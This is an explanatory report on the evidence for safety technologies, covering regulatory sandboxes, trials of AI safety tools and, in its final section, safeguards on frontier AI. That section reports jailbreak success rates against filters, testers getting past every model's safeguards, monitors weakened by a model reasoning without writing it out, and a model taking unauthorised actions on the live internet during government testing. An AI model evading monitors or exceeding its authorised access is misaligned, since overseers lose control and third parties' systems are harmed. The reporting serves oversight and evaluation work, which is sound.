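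The topics that mattered for the glovebox were very different from those that mattered for structural defects. The regulators took this as a reason to prefer broad principles to detailed rules. Two applications are weak evidence for this preference, especially since British nuclear regulation already relied on broad principles. ONR and the Environment Agency stress that the findings are "not formal regulatory positions", so a company could follow all of them and still fail to get approval.

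The exercise fed into *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a set of joint principles from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The principles sort AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how far the system acts on its own. The hardest systems to justify are those where a failure could cause serious harm and nobody would have time to check the output first, such as software that controls or protects a reactor.

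An AI system that looks harmless can still cause safety problems. In the regulators' example, an AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should. The regulators generally advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean no AI at all. They are not very concerned about the glovebox robot, because the risk that it damages the container may be negligible compared with the radiation that technicians avoid. But the principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and approval in one country would not bind the other two.

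### Trials on building sites

HSE's construction sandbox of 2023 used real products. HSE and its partner, Safetytech Accelerator, chose six technology companies from more than 200 and matched them with large contractors and clients, who acted as mentors. HSE's *Building the world's first Industrial Safetytech Regulatory Sandbox* (2023) describes five of the products:

- Machine Eye recognises people near machinery, like the digger cameras that contractors now require.
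- PLINX uses wireless sensors to keep people out of dangerous areas unless their job takes them there.
- EAVE makes ear defenders that record how much noise the wearer is exposed to.
- FYLD turns a worker's video of a job into a risk assessment.
- HAL Robotics makes software for programming robots and planning their movements.

The *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (RPF3) Evaluation* (2024), an outside evaluation commissioned by the government's science department (DSIT), reports that five projects finished and one company dropped out. The contractor Colas went on to use FYLD on other contracts. Another contractor, BAM, was introducing one of the products at a site, and Heathrow Airport was considering some of them. Continued use is better evidence than praise, since a contractor has little reason to keep a tool that its staff find useless. But FYLD also reduces paperwork, so Colas might have kept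 it even if it prevented no accidents.

The evaluation gives no injury figures and states that it was too early to observe long-term outcomes. Injury figures from an eight-month project would probably have shown little, but the companies could have counted how often people walked into danger zones with and without the tool.

Much of the evaluation instead concerns HSE's reputation. It relies heavily on interviews with people who ran the project or took part in it. It also cites the agreement of all 97 people at an HSE event as evidence that industry now sees HSE as an "enabling regulator". This is weak evidence because the event was HSE's own.

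It is also unclear what regulatory barrier the sandbox was meant to remove. KHL's *Six startups selected for first regulatory sandbox for industrial safetytech* described the products as "market-ready", and a British contractor does not need HSE's permission to fit a camera to a digger. Helen Balmforth, who led the work at HSE, said in the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *New technologies to improve health and safety performance* that many barriers, including regulation, were holding such technology back. CIIP, the Cambridge group that has written a guide to choosing safety technology, points to a different barrier in its *GIFIS White Paper 2026* (2026), which is that buyers face a crowded market and can't tell how much safety they would get for their money. If that is the main problem, firms need measurements of what the tools prevent more than they need conversations with HSE.

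A successor project, with a £249,580 government grant, focused on software that helps firms comply with safety rules. Balmforth's *Smarter Regulatory Sandbox* lists five tools that companies tried over three months. One compared firms' safety records with published standards, another looked for unsafe work in site video, and a third checked compliance automatically. Navatech's chatbot answered safety questions and drafted risk assessments, and an app called Vita checked workers for fatigue.

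The video tool was better at detecting trends in site efficiency than at detecting whether workers wore protective equipment, and a person had to check its findings. Audits were more reliable than incident records, which were patchy. Navatech won two commercial contracts. Its accuracy rose from 88% to 94% when it could use HSE's own data, which halved its errors. The government's case study, *New Smarter Regulatory Sandbox developed to increase compliance*, reports a 30% improvement in a language model's accuracy. That figure can't be derived from Balmforth's and may refer to a different test. Neither account reports any effect on injuries.

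### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, has run a more ambitious sandbox, the AI Airlock, since 2024. It accepted five of 40 applicants for the first round, and four finished. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), some of the software ran alongside doctors on real, anonymised patient data, but nobody used its output to make decisions about patients. This kept patients safe, but it also meant the trials could not show whether patients would do better or worse with the software.

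SmartGuideline looks up official treatment guidelines before answering clinical questions. In a test of 436 questions, it gave no invented answers, while a model without the guidelines gave 23. This is a large improvement, but a test of this size shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of invented answers is below about 1 in 146. A hospital that asked 1,000 questions a day could still get up to seven invented answers daily.

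Another project monitored how AI software performed at two hospitals and reviewed 180 reports. It found that staff at one hospital relied on the AI too much, partly because they were tired and short of time. A laboratory test of the software alone would not have shown this.

MHRA acknowledges the limits of these trials. It did not see the companies' test data or review their technical files. In a project with Philips, one language model generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports and another graded them, so both models might have made the same mistakes. The team did not have time to check whether the product's summaries were clinically accurate.

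The second round ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applicants. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), "real-world testing" in the Airlock means testing with past or synthetic data, which is not how most people would understand the term. Participants in this round's workshops warned that people check an AI's work less carefully as they get used to it being right, so a human reviewer who is an adequate safeguard at first may not remain one.

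Participants liked the Airlock, but their most consistent complaint was that it had not yet led to clear guidance. For example, they wanted to know which future changes to a device MHRA would approve in advance, as the FDA does through change control plans. MHRA's report recommends new legal provisions for such plans, which a sandbox cannot enact. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, the programme is still expanding. A third round, with funding for three years, opened in October 2026 and focuses on monitoring devices after sale. A separate Airlock for mental health followed on 23 November.

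### Fewer human inspections of railway track

American freight railways want to replace some human track inspections with instruments carried on trains that measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails. Rules from 1971 generally require inspectors to look at certain tracks at least twice a week. The Association of American Railroads asked FRA, the rail regulator, to let its members cut this to twice a month if they also measured the geometry at least monthly. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports the railways' claim that safety improved during BNSF and Norfolk Southern's long tests of this approach.

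The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, objects that bad geometry is only a fraction of what can go wrong with track and that finding many other defects takes a person, according to the think tank Aii's *Automated track inspection goes national*. The union may be right, even though it also has jobs to protect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors on a line miss 20 geometry defects and 10 others each year. After the railway brings in the instruments and halves the inspections, it misses 5 geometry defects and 20 others. Missed geometry defects have fallen by 75%, but the total has fallen only from 30 to 25, and the line may be less safe than before if the other defects are more dangerous. A test that reports only defects the instruments can measure therefore can't show whether the change made the line safer.

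FRA's position changed with the administration. By late 2024 it had refused requests from BNSF, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern to expand their programmes and proposed a rule requiring railways to ensure that automated inspection did not eliminate jobs, according to Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*. The railways' association filed its request in April 2025. On 5 December FRA granted a five-year waiver that let railways reduce visual inspections to no fewer than one a week. Railway Age counted at least 12 conditions, and Aii notes that railways must also respond to defects faster.

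The railways had asked to cut visual inspections from about 104 a year to 24, and FRA allowed 52. For a defect that only a person can see, the average wait for the next inspection rises from just under two days to three and a half, and would have been more than a week under the railways' proposal. Whether the longer wait matters depends on how quickly such defects become dangerous, which the waiver could help to establish.

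FRA has made the waiver's effect on safety harder to measure than it needed to be. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presents the waiver as a way to collect safety data. But every participating railway gets the same reduction in inspections and has some choice over where to use it. Leffler reported in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that CSX planned to start on parts of its network in July 2026. If a railway picks its best-maintained lines, they will probably have fewer derailments however often inspectors check them. FRA could have chosen at random which lines kept two inspections a week.

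Without such a comparison, people will draw conclusions from individual accidents. Four trains derailed in 2026 on a Norfolk Southern line near Altoona, Pennsylvania. The line came under the waiver on 2 August, but the railway said it had not automated inspection there, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). If so, neither the derailments nor a year without any would be evidence of how well the new method works.

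A temporary waiver can also last a long time. The Long Island Rail Road, a commuter line in New York, still has an earlier waiver with no expiry date (FRA, 2025).

Companies do not always want such relief. In 2020 Congress authorised the pipeline safety regulator to run pilots in which operators could try new technology in place of some existing requirements. About three years later, the operators' trade associations told Congress that no operator had applied, and blamed the conditions attached. Railways pursued their track inspection waiver through several refusals, perhaps because it offered a large and immediate saving in labour. Companies will therefore tend to use waivers to test the technologies that save them the most money, which may not be those that would prevent the most deaths.

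### Plans for more sandboxes

In January 2026, ministers wrote to British regulators asking for plans to support safe innovation with AI. In their letter to the rail regulator, they suggested four steps: explain how existing rules apply to AI, make approval processes compatible with it, consider releasing data, and create sandboxes "where beneficial". The Office of Rail and Road replied in May with its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), which contains six actions. The regulator promised a digital safety strategy by September and updated guidance on companies' legal duties by December. It promised only to report by March 2027 on whether sandboxes or other new methods might help.

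This caution seems right. A review of the main rail safety regulations had found that companies knew little about the existing standards and guidance. If ignorance of the rules is holding companies back, a clear document will help the whole industry, not just the few companies admitted to a sandbox.

The European Union has made sandboxes compulsory for its member states. The AI Act originally gave each state until August 2026 to have at least one running, and amendments passed in 2026 moved the deadline to August 2027. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, though it must still pay for any damage it causes. At the end, it can get a report on what it did and learned, and the authorities and the bodies that assess products must take that report "positively into account". This is less than approval, but more than the British nuclear sandbox or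 the Airlock offers.

Such a report is only as reliable as the trial behind it. Companies volunteer for sandboxes, and organisers then choose those most likely to finish. The Airlock's first round, for instance, favoured applicants that already had data and somewhere to test. The successful ones were probably more careful than the average supplier, so their results may make the technology look better than it is. This is not a serious problem if the organisers want to find gaps in the rules, since a few capable companies are enough for that. The nuclear workshops found several gaps without running any software. But the selection does matter when a company or minister cites a sandbox as proof that a product prevents accidents.

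Workers bear most of the risk if a regulator relaxes a rule too early. Participants in the nuclear sandbox suggested running an AI in parallel with an existing method to understand its performance. A railway could do the same on a sample of lines, keeping both weekly inspections and recording whether the inspectors, the instruments or both found each defect. The railway would save no labour on those lines during the trial, so FRA would probably have to make the trial a condition of the waiver.

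## Trials and surveys of AI-based safety tools

An AI-based safety tool works if fewer people get hurt with it than without it. A randomised trial tests this most directly. A before-and-after study with a comparison group is weaker, and one without a comparison group is weaker still. Accuracy tests can show whether a camera detects a drowsy driver, but not whether the driver then stops. A supplier's story about a satisfied customer is the weakest evidence, because suppliers choose which customers to write about.

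### A randomised trial in breast screening

A Swedish trial of breast screening is an example of strong evidence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. In the AI group, software sorted the X-rays into those needing one reader and those needing two, and helped the readers spot suspicious areas.

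*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear. An earlier analysis found that the AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

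The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round. They were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% only just met that test.

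At these rates, radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Many of the other 65 would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancer, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

### Cameras that watch drivers

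Studies of fatigue cameras in trucks are much less rigorous. A typical system shines infrared light on the driver's face and tracks the eyelids. If the eyes stay closed for about a second and a half, an alarm sounds and the seat may vibrate.

Between 2011 and 2015, one large Australian freight company fitted 342 trucks with cameras made by Seeing Machines. At first the cameras only recorded. Then the company switched on the alarms. In the last stage, staff at Seeing Machines also checked each clip and told the company at once if the driver was drowsy, so that a dispatcher could suggest a break or send a replacement. Fatigue events per hour fell by 66% with the alarms alone and by 94% when staff also alerted the company. The 16 trucks that went through all three stages showed similar falls.

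These are large effects, but there was no comparison group, and the company may have changed other things over those years. Seeing Machines paid for the research, and its staff decided which clips counted as fatigue. The count would also fall if drivers started wearing sunglasses that block infrared light. Seeing Machines was also a partner in a nine-month study of 10 trucks and more than 100 drivers, described in Monash University's *World-first study tests distraction and fatigue in drivers*. Much of the Australian evidence therefore involves one manufacturer.

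Booker, Cori and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of camera-based fatigue and distraction detection technology*, followed 12 rural trucks before and after the alarms were switched on. Fatigue events fell by half (plausible range 30% to 60%) but then gradually rose again, which suggests that drivers got used to the alarm. A trial of a few months may therefore overstate how much a camera will reduce fatigue events over five years. Habituation might also explain why a call from the dispatcher made such a difference at the freight company, since drivers find it harder to ignore a person than an alarm.

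Both studies counted drowsy moments rather than crashes, because fatigue crashes are rare. If one truck in 500 has a fatigue crash each year, a trial would need about 50 such crashes in the group without cameras to have an 80% chance of detecting that cameras halve the rate. It would have to follow 25,000 trucks without cameras and another 25,000 with them for a year. Only very large fleets or insurers could run such a trial, whereas researchers could measure the effect of automatic braking from police reports on millions of cars. Random assignment is feasible, since American researchers once assigned 79 truck drivers to a drowsiness monitor and 24 to a control group, but that is far too few drivers to measure crashes. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) noted that many fatigue devices had never been tested in an independent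 randomised study.

Accuracy also varies a lot between products. The Australian Automobile Association tested several in cars, according to the motoring organisation NRMA. Subaru's built-in system detected only about 10% of episodes of severe impairment, and a third of its alarms were false. Still, a near-crash was 16 times more likely when an alarm sounded. A steering wheel meant to detect fatigue from the driver's heartbeat never gave a fatigue alarm, because drivers kept moving their hands.

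A camera that detects fatigue well can still fail to prevent crashes if drivers rely on it to keep them awake. The European Commission's *In-vehicle detection and warning devices* warns that some may drive for longer instead of stopping for a nap. *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, from Australia's truck regulator, the NHVR, reports that haulage firms taking part in its research called the technology a "game changer", but adds that evaluation was still in its early stages.

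Most of the figures for mines come from suppliers. A brochure from SITECH (2018) claims an average cut of 80% in fatigue events. Optalert's *How a Large Mining Operation Reduced Fatigue Risk by 98%* describes a South American mine that had been recording nearly 60 haul truck incidents a year. A cut in fatigue risk is not the same as a cut in incidents, so a buyer would want to know how many incidents remained. In a study reported by TimminsToday, 17 volunteers wore monitors, and their fatigue peaked as they switched from day to night shifts. This finding is useful for planning rosters but doesn't show that the monitors made anyone safer.

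After dump trucks collided at an Australian mine, the NSW Resources Regulator recommended real-time fatigue monitoring. The recommendation is probably sensible, given the results in trucks. But Talebi, Drews and colleagues, who held focus groups with 44 operators of mine haulage vehicles, caution that findings about fatigue in other industries are hard to apply to mining, partly because of conditions such as dim light.

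### Cameras that look for people or missing helmets

There is even less evidence for cameras that detect missing protective gear or people near machines. One company told HSE that its cameras had reduced accidents, but the published entry gives no numbers. In HSE's second sandbox, a video tool was better at spotting trends in efficiency than at checking protective equipment. *The Future of Mine Safety*, a 2023 review of anti-collision systems for underground mines, lists commercial monitoring products with links to the makers' own websites.

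Suppliers' figures can be weaker evidence than they appear. *Making safety tech work* (Fan and Authried), a May 2026 white paper from the University of Cambridge and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), describes a safety harness that sounds an alert if a worker at height has not hooked on properly. A chemical company used it for about four months while building a warehouse in Shenzhen, and reported no falls and a 92% reduction in the risk of a fall. Alerts fell from 26 in the first month to 2 in the last, also a 92% drop, so the supplier seems to have used alerts as its measure of risk. Alerts would have fallen anyway if workers spent less time at height as the warehouse neared completion. Most sites of that size would also be expected to have no falls in four months with ordinary harnesses.

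Better evidence doesn't have to be expensive. A contractor fitting cameras to 100 diggers could have the cameras record silently for a month, then switch on the alarms at a randomly chosen half of its sites and compare how often people walked into the danger zones.

### False alarms when danger is rare

As with alcohol sensors in cars, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the danger is rare enough. Let p be the share of checks in which there is real danger, s the share of those that set off the alarm, and f the share of safe checks that also set it off. The share of alarms that are real is then

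ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a camera checks a truck driver once a minute and is as accurate as the Swedish screening with AI, so that s is 80.5% and f is 1.5%. Suppose also that the driver is dangerously drowsy in 1 minute out of 1,000. In 100,000 checks, the camera detects about 80 of the 100 drowsy minutes and gives a false alarm in about 1,500 of the other 99,900, so about 5% of its alarms are real. In a ten-hour shift, the driver hears about nine false alarms, and hears a real one about once every two shifts.

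The same accuracy works better in breast screening because about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, so roughly 30% of the positive results were correct. A false positive also leads to more tests by a doctor, who can correct the mistake, whereas the truck driver has to judge alone, at speed and possibly half asleep.

For half its alarms to be correct, the camera could give a false alarm in only about 1 of every 1,240 safe minutes. In the trucks that Booker and colleagues studied, close to half of fatigue alerts (49%) were correct, while 32% were false and 18% were caused by distraction. Other systems do worse. *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection* used clips from 4,851 vehicles of a logistics company whose cameras had a high false alarm rate and could not reliably tell fatigue from other behaviour.

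A manufacturer can cut false alarms by waiting until the driver's eyes have been closed for longer, but the camera will then miss more drowsy drivers. This may still be the better choice if drivers act on more of the alarms as a result. For example, a camera that catches 60% of drowsy spells helps in all of those cases if drivers act on every alarm. A camera that catches 80% helps in only 27% of drowsy spells if it gives so many false alarms that drivers act on just a third of its alarms. Testers who measure only how many drowsy spells each camera detects would wrongly choose the second.

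### What firms use AI for

*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes HSE's attempt to find out how British companies use AI. The researchers collected examples from HSE staff and ran an anonymous survey between August and November 2024, which they shared mainly through LinkedIn. They found 247 uses in 14 sectors.

A quarter of these involved writing safety documents, such as risk assessments, which was the most common use in the sample. Cameras that look for people or hazards made up 10%, driver monitoring 9% and drone inspections 6%. Using AI to write a risk assessment saves time, but the assessment prevents accidents only if somebody thinks about the hazards and acts on them. One company said that GPT-4 wrote its documents with more than 90% accuracy. Its managers checked the documents, and the company did not use the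 model for high-risk work.

Respondents worried that staff would rely too much on AI, ignore frequent warnings, or lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. The managers who check an AI's risk assessments today mostly learned by writing their own, but their successors may not have that experience. The survey did not measure whether anyone had become less skilled.

The obstacles respondents mentioned most often were poor or missing data, a shortage of people who understand AI, and old computer systems that do not work well with new ones. Camera users also had trouble with blind spots and slow internet connections on site. For nearly a quarter of the camera systems, respondents did not know what kind of AI they were using, which makes it hard to ask a supplier the right questions.

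Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative. It cannot be used to estimate the share of British firms that use AI, because people who use it had more reason to answer. The researchers also excluded 47 entries that were duplicates, wish lists or otherwise invalid, including some that only expressed negative opinions of AI. The exclusions make sense for a list of uses, but they may have removed people with good reasons for not using the tools.

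### Surveys by safety bodies and software companies

American surveys suggest that AI is now common in safety departments. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, and Wolters Kluwer Enablon, which sells safety software, surveyed 1,053 American safety professionals. Occupational Health & Safety's *AI in Workplace Safety Moves Beyond Experimentation* (2026) reports that 20% said AI was extensively integrated into their safety programmes, 62% described moderate or limited use, 16% were exploring or testing it, and 2% neither used AI nor planned to. In a survey by the American Society of Safety Professionals, 86% of companies were exploring or implementing AI, and two-thirds of those had started within the past two years, according to EHS Today's *AI Adoption Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026).

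Sphera, another software supplier, got a much lower figure in its 2025 survey of 300 senior people who work to prevent major industrial accidents such as explosions. IT Brief UK's *AI adoption in process safety rising but impact on incidents lags* (2025) reports that 42% used AI or planned to, and that a third of organisations lacked the expertise to use it well. It also reports that 52% of firms that outsource some of this work use AI, compared with 29% of those that don't. These two figures probably include firms that only plan to use AI, because 55% of respondents outsource, which makes the weighted average 42%.

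The American and Sphera surveys used different questions, covered different people and took place some time apart, so the gap between their results is not necessarily a contradiction. For example, a safety manager who drafts emails with a chatbot might report limited use of AI, but that use has little to do with preventing a refinery explosion.

Both software companies benefit if AI looks widespread, because customers don't like to fall behind. But Sphera also reported that the share of respondents who were very confident they could reduce the risk of major accidents fell from 35% to 27% in a year, and it concluded that a decade of new technology had done little to reduce incidents. That conclusion may not hurt its sales, because the company recommends more connected software as the remedy.

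### Does weak evidence hold firms back?

The Cambridge group argues that firms hold back because they can't tell how much safety they would get for their money. In support, Fan and Authried cite research reviews that found many studies on developing digital safety tools but few on whether injuries fell. Without that evidence, managers struggle to justify the cost, and workers see little reason to change their habits.

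This is plausible for expensive devices, but the surveys only partly support it. American safety departments have adopted AI quickly without good evidence that it prevents injuries, presumably because much of it is cheap and saves time. HSE's respondents complained mainly about data, skills and old systems. Fan and Authried themselves say that firms adopt technology chiefly to cut costs or raise output. If so, a firm that bears little of the cost of injuries will not adopt a tool merely because it has been clearly shown to prevent them. Researchers could test this by checking whether sales rise after a good independent trial, but nobody has yet run such a trial for most of these tools.

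The white paper ranks four kinds of technology to help buyers compare products. Prevention removes the hazard, for example by having a robot clean the outside of a tall building. Precaution covers monitoring and physical protection, such as guardrails and harnesses. Prediction uses past data to find where accidents are likely. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's, for example, combines records of incidents, training and audits to decide which of its more than 2,000 locations managers should visit. Protection means equipment such as helmets, which only make an accident less severe.

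The ranking is a useful reminder to ask whether a machine could do the dangerous job before buying an alarm for the person who does it. But it puts guardrails and camera alarms in the same group, although a guardrail works even if nobody is paying attention. The hierarchy of controls, the older ranking on which Fan and Authried build, puts physical barriers above warnings. A buyer can't use either ranking to decide which of two cameras is better and needs test results for that.

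### Surveillance and consent

Workers often object to these tools because a camera that warns them can also be used to report them. Fan and Authried list privacy among the most common obstacles and note that workers who distrust a device may wear it incorrectly or switch features off. This makes the data worse, and managers lose confidence in the tool too. HSE's respondents said that constant monitoring could cause stress.

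In Queensland's coal mines, employers legally need the workforce's consent before introducing a new way of assessing whether people are fit for duty. Bongers, the chief technology officer of SmartCap, which makes a wearable fatigue monitor, described these mines as the one glaring exception to the worldwide adoption of fatigue monitoring. Bongers had a product to sell and may have exaggerated its popularity elsewhere. But if the claim is roughly right, many miners elsewhere may have accepted monitoring only because they had no veto. In early 2019, an initiative at two Queensland sites tried to win consent by consulting workers and their representatives.

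The terms that airline unions accepted are a useful model. They rule out punishment for honest mistakes and give the union a seat on the committee that reviews reports. Some firms outside aviation have adopted parts of this model. One company in HSE's study has supervisors review what its cameras flag and does not let software discipline anyone. For truck firms, NHVR's *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology* (2024) includes forms for recording a conversation with the driver after an alert.

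Banning fatigue alerts to employers would protect drivers' privacy but might lead to more deaths, since fatigue events at the Australian freight company fell much further once dispatchers knew about them. An employer who learns that a driver has nodded off also cannot responsibly let that driver continue. It would be fairer to let the dispatcher order a rest, keep the clip out of disciplinary files, and pay the driver for the lost hours. Drivers who lose money each time the camera catches them have a good reason to buy sunglasses that prevent it from detecting fatigue.

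## The record of cooperation on safeguards for frontier AI

No trial like the Swedish one in breast screening has measured whether safeguards on frontier AI prevent harm. The evidence is mostly test reports, company disclosures, laws and parliamentary findings, much of it written by the companies and governments involved. Companies choose which faults to disclose, and government testers have some reason to soften their criticism of companies they depend on for access, so admissions of failure are usually better evidence than announcements of success.

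### Filters and monitors

A request filter is usually a separate AI model that reads what the user asks and what the main model answers. It stops exchanges that look like help with, for example, a biological weapon. In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures for one such filter. Of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get forbidden help, 86% succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it. The filter also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. By January 2026 the company had a version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests.

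An average success rate means less for an AI filter than for a digger camera, which has to cope with fog but not with deliberate attacks. An attacker can try a thousand approaches, keep the one that works and share it. So testers also measure how long experts need to get past a filter. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time it needed to do so for biological misuse had risen from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

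Companies also search for weaknesses themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many weaknesses in the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. The company says it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence than AISI's.

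Behaviour monitors watch AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and alerts a person or stops the work if something looks wrong. This safeguard may be getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar change in its latest models.

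Other tools monitor a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers can train a detector to recognise patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany attempts to conceal something, for example. Anthropic runs such monitors in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. This admission is more credible because Lindsey's team builds these tools and would benefit from overselling them.

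Companies usually combine several safeguards. Combining safeguards, like combining a robot's camera and laser scanner, helps much less if they fail together, and safeguards trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same requests. For many dangerous uses of frontier AI, nobody has a backup as simple and well understood as the laser scanner.

### How governments test models

Britain founded AISI in November 2023. The United States created a counterpart in its Commerce Department. In August 2024, the American body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

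Companies often give government testers two versions of a model: one without safeguards, so they can find out how much it could help an attacker at worst, and one with safeguards, so they can find out how hard that help is to get. Companies have also shared prototype filters and descriptions of how they work, which lets testers find in days what might take an outsider months.

The tests can themselves be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident AISI reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's testing. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its safeguards against hacking. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems because another company's test environment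 was misconfigured. Unlike an NHTSA crash test, which endangers no one on the road, a test of a hacking model needs secure containment as well as a good examiner.

### Findings that changed a safeguard

The best evidence for joint testing comes from two company disclosures in September 2025. OpenAI said the American testers had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. In some circumstances, the weaknesses could have let an attacker take over that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led it to change its software, enforcement or filter training. Anthropic said that one discovery by the government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

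*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. It is hard to know how many of these the companies would have found anyway, or how many reports they read but did not act on. American accident investigators publish each recommendation and whether the recipient acted on it. A similar list for frontier AI, with the technical details removed, would show much more about whether cooperation works than a few success stories.

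If AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, the company decides. AISI can try to persuade the company, warn ministers or publish its findings, but if it publishes, it might lose access to the next model.

### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the reason as making sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in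 a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The administration then changed its mind, as The Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI could only wait, because it has no legal power to demand a model.

A British law might not have helped much. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company facing both that law and a conflicting request from its own government could release the model in Britain later. AISI would then see it after millions of Americans had started using it. Legal power would be more useful against a company that simply didn't want to be tested.

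### The unpublished American framework

An executive order of June 2026 set up a separate American process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies measure these abilities with classified tests. If a model passes a secret threshold, the agencies ask the developer to give the government up to 30 days' access before first releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

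The administration finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to give key documents to a non-profit, despite reaching an agreement with it in September. The administration has good reason to keep the tests secret, since attackers could learn from them what to try, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who can appeal and what happens after a bad result.

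CAISI has also become less open. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that three of the centre's senior officials will report to two White House officials. Critics fear the move will let politics influence the centre's results, while others hope it will bring more money and attention.

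It is not always clear how voluntary the American arrangements are. CNBC reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had begun deciding which organisations could use new models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Either way, companies that want government contracts and goodwill may find a request hard to refuse.

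### Promises that became duties

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. More companies joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of them on how far their public conduct matched the promises. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. Companies have reasons not to publish details of their security, so the lower score partly reflects a lack of disclosure, but outsiders couldn't tell which companies were protecting their models carefully.

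At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks by late 2025. This promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a document. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic keeps a public archive of safety goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified".

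Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The closest precedent, the aviation safety team that pools airlines' data, includes the regulator and the unions. The forum's members are all companies, so outsiders can't easily find out how much the members share or whether one company's warning has led another to fix anything.

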